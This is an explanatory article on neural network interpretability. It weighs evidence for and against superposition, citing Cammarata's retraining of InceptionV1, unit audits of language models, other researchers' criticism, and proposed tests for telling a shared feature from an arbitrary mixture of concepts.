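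Cammarata looked at both this negative side and the positive one, and made new visualisations that stay closer to the activations of real images. He thinks the old visualisations misled everybody because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs. A search for the image that most activates the unit could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, and the viewer would then see an animal. This explanation fits a known weakness of such images, which include anything that raises the activation at all.

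The unit's response to flames and water jets is good evidence that it detects a V shape, since there would be no reason to expect that response if it detected a mixture of cats and cars. But V shapes are easy to find in photographs once someone is looking for them. The V-shape interpretation also has to explain the cat legs and predict which pointed things don't excite the unit.

The second example in *Zoom In* was a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog units. Leiphone reports a new interpretation, in which these units detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and looks the same on both sides, as many cars and dogs do. Cammarata says he has never seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example. The most direct evidence for superposition in vision networks was therefore a single case, and one of the people who found it no longer believes it shows superposition.

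### How units might come to cover several things

Many units look like arbitrary mixtures, even if they aren't. Cammarata explains this by a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit develops new responses from old ones during training. In Leiphone's example, a unit first responds to fields of rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things, dogs standing in flower fields, and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the unit was an arbitrary mixture.

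A unit whose responses form a chain resembles the categories Rosch described, whose members need not all share a feature. No short label covers the unit's responses, but the way they developed makes sense. That history helps someone predict the unit's activity on a new photograph only if it also shows where the chain stops. With enough steps, we could probably connect any two things through some colour, shape or setting, so a proposed chain needs evidence from observing the unit during training. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least interpretable units he could find. He reports that they spread to neighbouring features.

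### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata got stronger evidence by changing the network. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which he says overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the units in that layer easily interpretable.

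A shortage of units can't be the whole explanation for the jumble in the old layer. If the network had too few units for its concepts, the new layer, with no more units in total, should be a jumble too. The exact percentage deserves less weight, because "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's judgement and his tools for visualising units have improved since the first study, which would raise the figure for any network. But better tools aren't the only cause, since the original design still produces messy late layers when he retrains it.

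The last layer is also the easiest place for a network to have readable units, because it is closest to the 1,000 category names. Cammarata reports that the network is broadly readable throughout, but gives no comparable figure for the middle layers.

He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, units in the small networks should have more arbitrary mixtures of concepts, but he found that they had broader concepts instead. A small network might have one unit for cars, while a large one has separate units for many kinds of car.

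Leiphone describes an even more extreme test, which cut one early layer of InceptionV1, 3b, from 480 units to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten units were readable. One covered curves and rings, replacing the ten original curve detectors, and two others covered round shapes. This is not decisive evidence against superposition, which should work best for concepts that rarely appear together, such as the dog and the car in the toy example. Curves and edges appear in nearly every photograph, so a network would gain little from overlapping them. Shrinking a late layer, where most concepts are rare, would test the hypothesis better, and the small versions of the whole network come closer to that test.

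Other results fit less well with the claim that newer designs are easier to read. In the prediction test by Zimmermann and colleagues, people found newer and larger networks no easier than InceptionV1. The researchers sampled units from many layers and used fixed sets of example images, so their result could reflect the examples as much as the units. Unlike Cammarata's figure, however, it measures prediction. A natural next step would be to run the test on both the original and the retrained InceptionV1.

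### Evidence and criticism from language models

Most of the dispute over the essay concerns language models, and Cammarata makes a similar claim about them. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he looked separately at the positive and negative activations of each unit, which he calls its two poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand another 2–4%.

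A unit can represent one concept with its positive activations and another with its negative activations. Counting the positive and negative poles separately gives two poles with one concept each, even though the unit has two concepts. In a vision network with ReLU, negative activations never reach the next layer, so counting by pole and counting by unit give closer results.

The figure is also far above earlier ones. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of units, by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard of success have all changed since then, and we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each change contributed to the difference.

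*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions that MIT Technology Review collected from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much.

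Potts's objection fairly describes an informal essay, at least in the parts that rest on the author's own reading of units. Hilton objects instead that we could know the concept of every unit and still not understand how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of units matter.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on this problem. The study kept only the most active units in 23 open language models and measured how many each model needed for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 units for each piece of text. Even if every one had a clear label, nobody could read an explanation that long. The study doesn't test whether each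 unit has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

In a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues report more formal evidence on that point, also from a language model. Most units had only one kind of use, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a unit, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic. None of this settles the matter for vision, where the case still depends mainly on one family of networks and a few famous units.

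### How much counts as one thing

The number of concepts a unit has depends partly on how we count them. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 100 images, which show 40 cat faces, 20 fox faces, 25 car fronts, 10 flames and 5 water jets. The unit has five concepts if we count by ordinary nouns, three if we sort the images into animals, vehicles and everything else, and may have only one if we group them by shape. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the units they inspected to be polysemantic, but researchers with a different sense of what belongs together could have reached a different number from the same formulas.

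Cammarata also notes that lowering the activation threshold tends to add related things to the list of things a unit responds to. In his example from a language model, a unit for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He therefore thinks the exact count matters little and the important question is why these things share a unit.

The choice between one broad concept and a list is partly empirical, because a broad label implies which other images should activate the unit. Suppose the dataset contains 160 images of the five kinds of thing, including the 100 that activate the unit, and 95 of those 100 have a V-shaped outline. How well "V shape" fits the unit depends on how many images in the whole dataset have a V-shaped outline.

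| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the five kinds | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| "V shape", if 110 images have one | 95% | 86% | 83% |
| "V shape", if 400 images have one | 95% | 24% | 23% |

The 100 images that activate the unit most strongly are the same in the second and third rows. In the second row, the single concept is shorter than the list and fits better, so we should accept it. In the third row, most V shapes don't activate the unit, and "V shape" loosely describes a few subjects that activate it strongly.

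### Telling a shared feature from an arbitrary mixture

Drawings would be a good first test of the cat-and-car unit, as they were for the curve detectors. If the unit detects V shapes, a drawn V should excite it, and the response should change smoothly as we widen the angle or turn the V on its side. The response should mostly disappear if we edit a cat's face to have a round outline, even though the image is still recognizably a cat. If the unit instead responds to a mixture of cats and cars, the drawn V should barely excite it, and the round-faced cat should still excite it.

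The unit's inputs provide a second check, and we can compute them exactly, as *DUNE* does. If cats and cars excite the unit through the same earlier units, perhaps ones for slanting edges, they probably share a feature. Separate inputs would be weaker evidence of a mixture, since a unit that detects only dogs might use different inputs for left-facing and right-facing heads.

People are good at finding common themes, even among unrelated images, so any such study also needs fake units. Researchers could mix the images that most strongly activate one unit with those that most strongly activate an unrelated unit, present them as the images of a single unit, and ask the same judges what they have in common. If the judges find a convincing answer for half of the fakes, their answers for real units are weak evidence that each unit has one concept.

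None of these tests directly checks whether the pairing is "arbitrary", but training the same network many times would. If superposition lets a network pack its concepts in many almost equally good ways, car fronts should share a unit with different concepts when the random starting weights change. But they should repeatedly end up with cat faces if the two share a unit because of their shape.

Suppose we train 20 networks, each with one unit that responds to car fronts and one other thing, with 100 equally likely candidates for the second thing. Cat faces would be the second thing in three or more networks in only about one in a thousand such experiments. The 100 candidates would all have to appear with cars as rarely as cat faces do, because superposition would also tend to pair car fronts with things that are seldom in the same photograph as a car.
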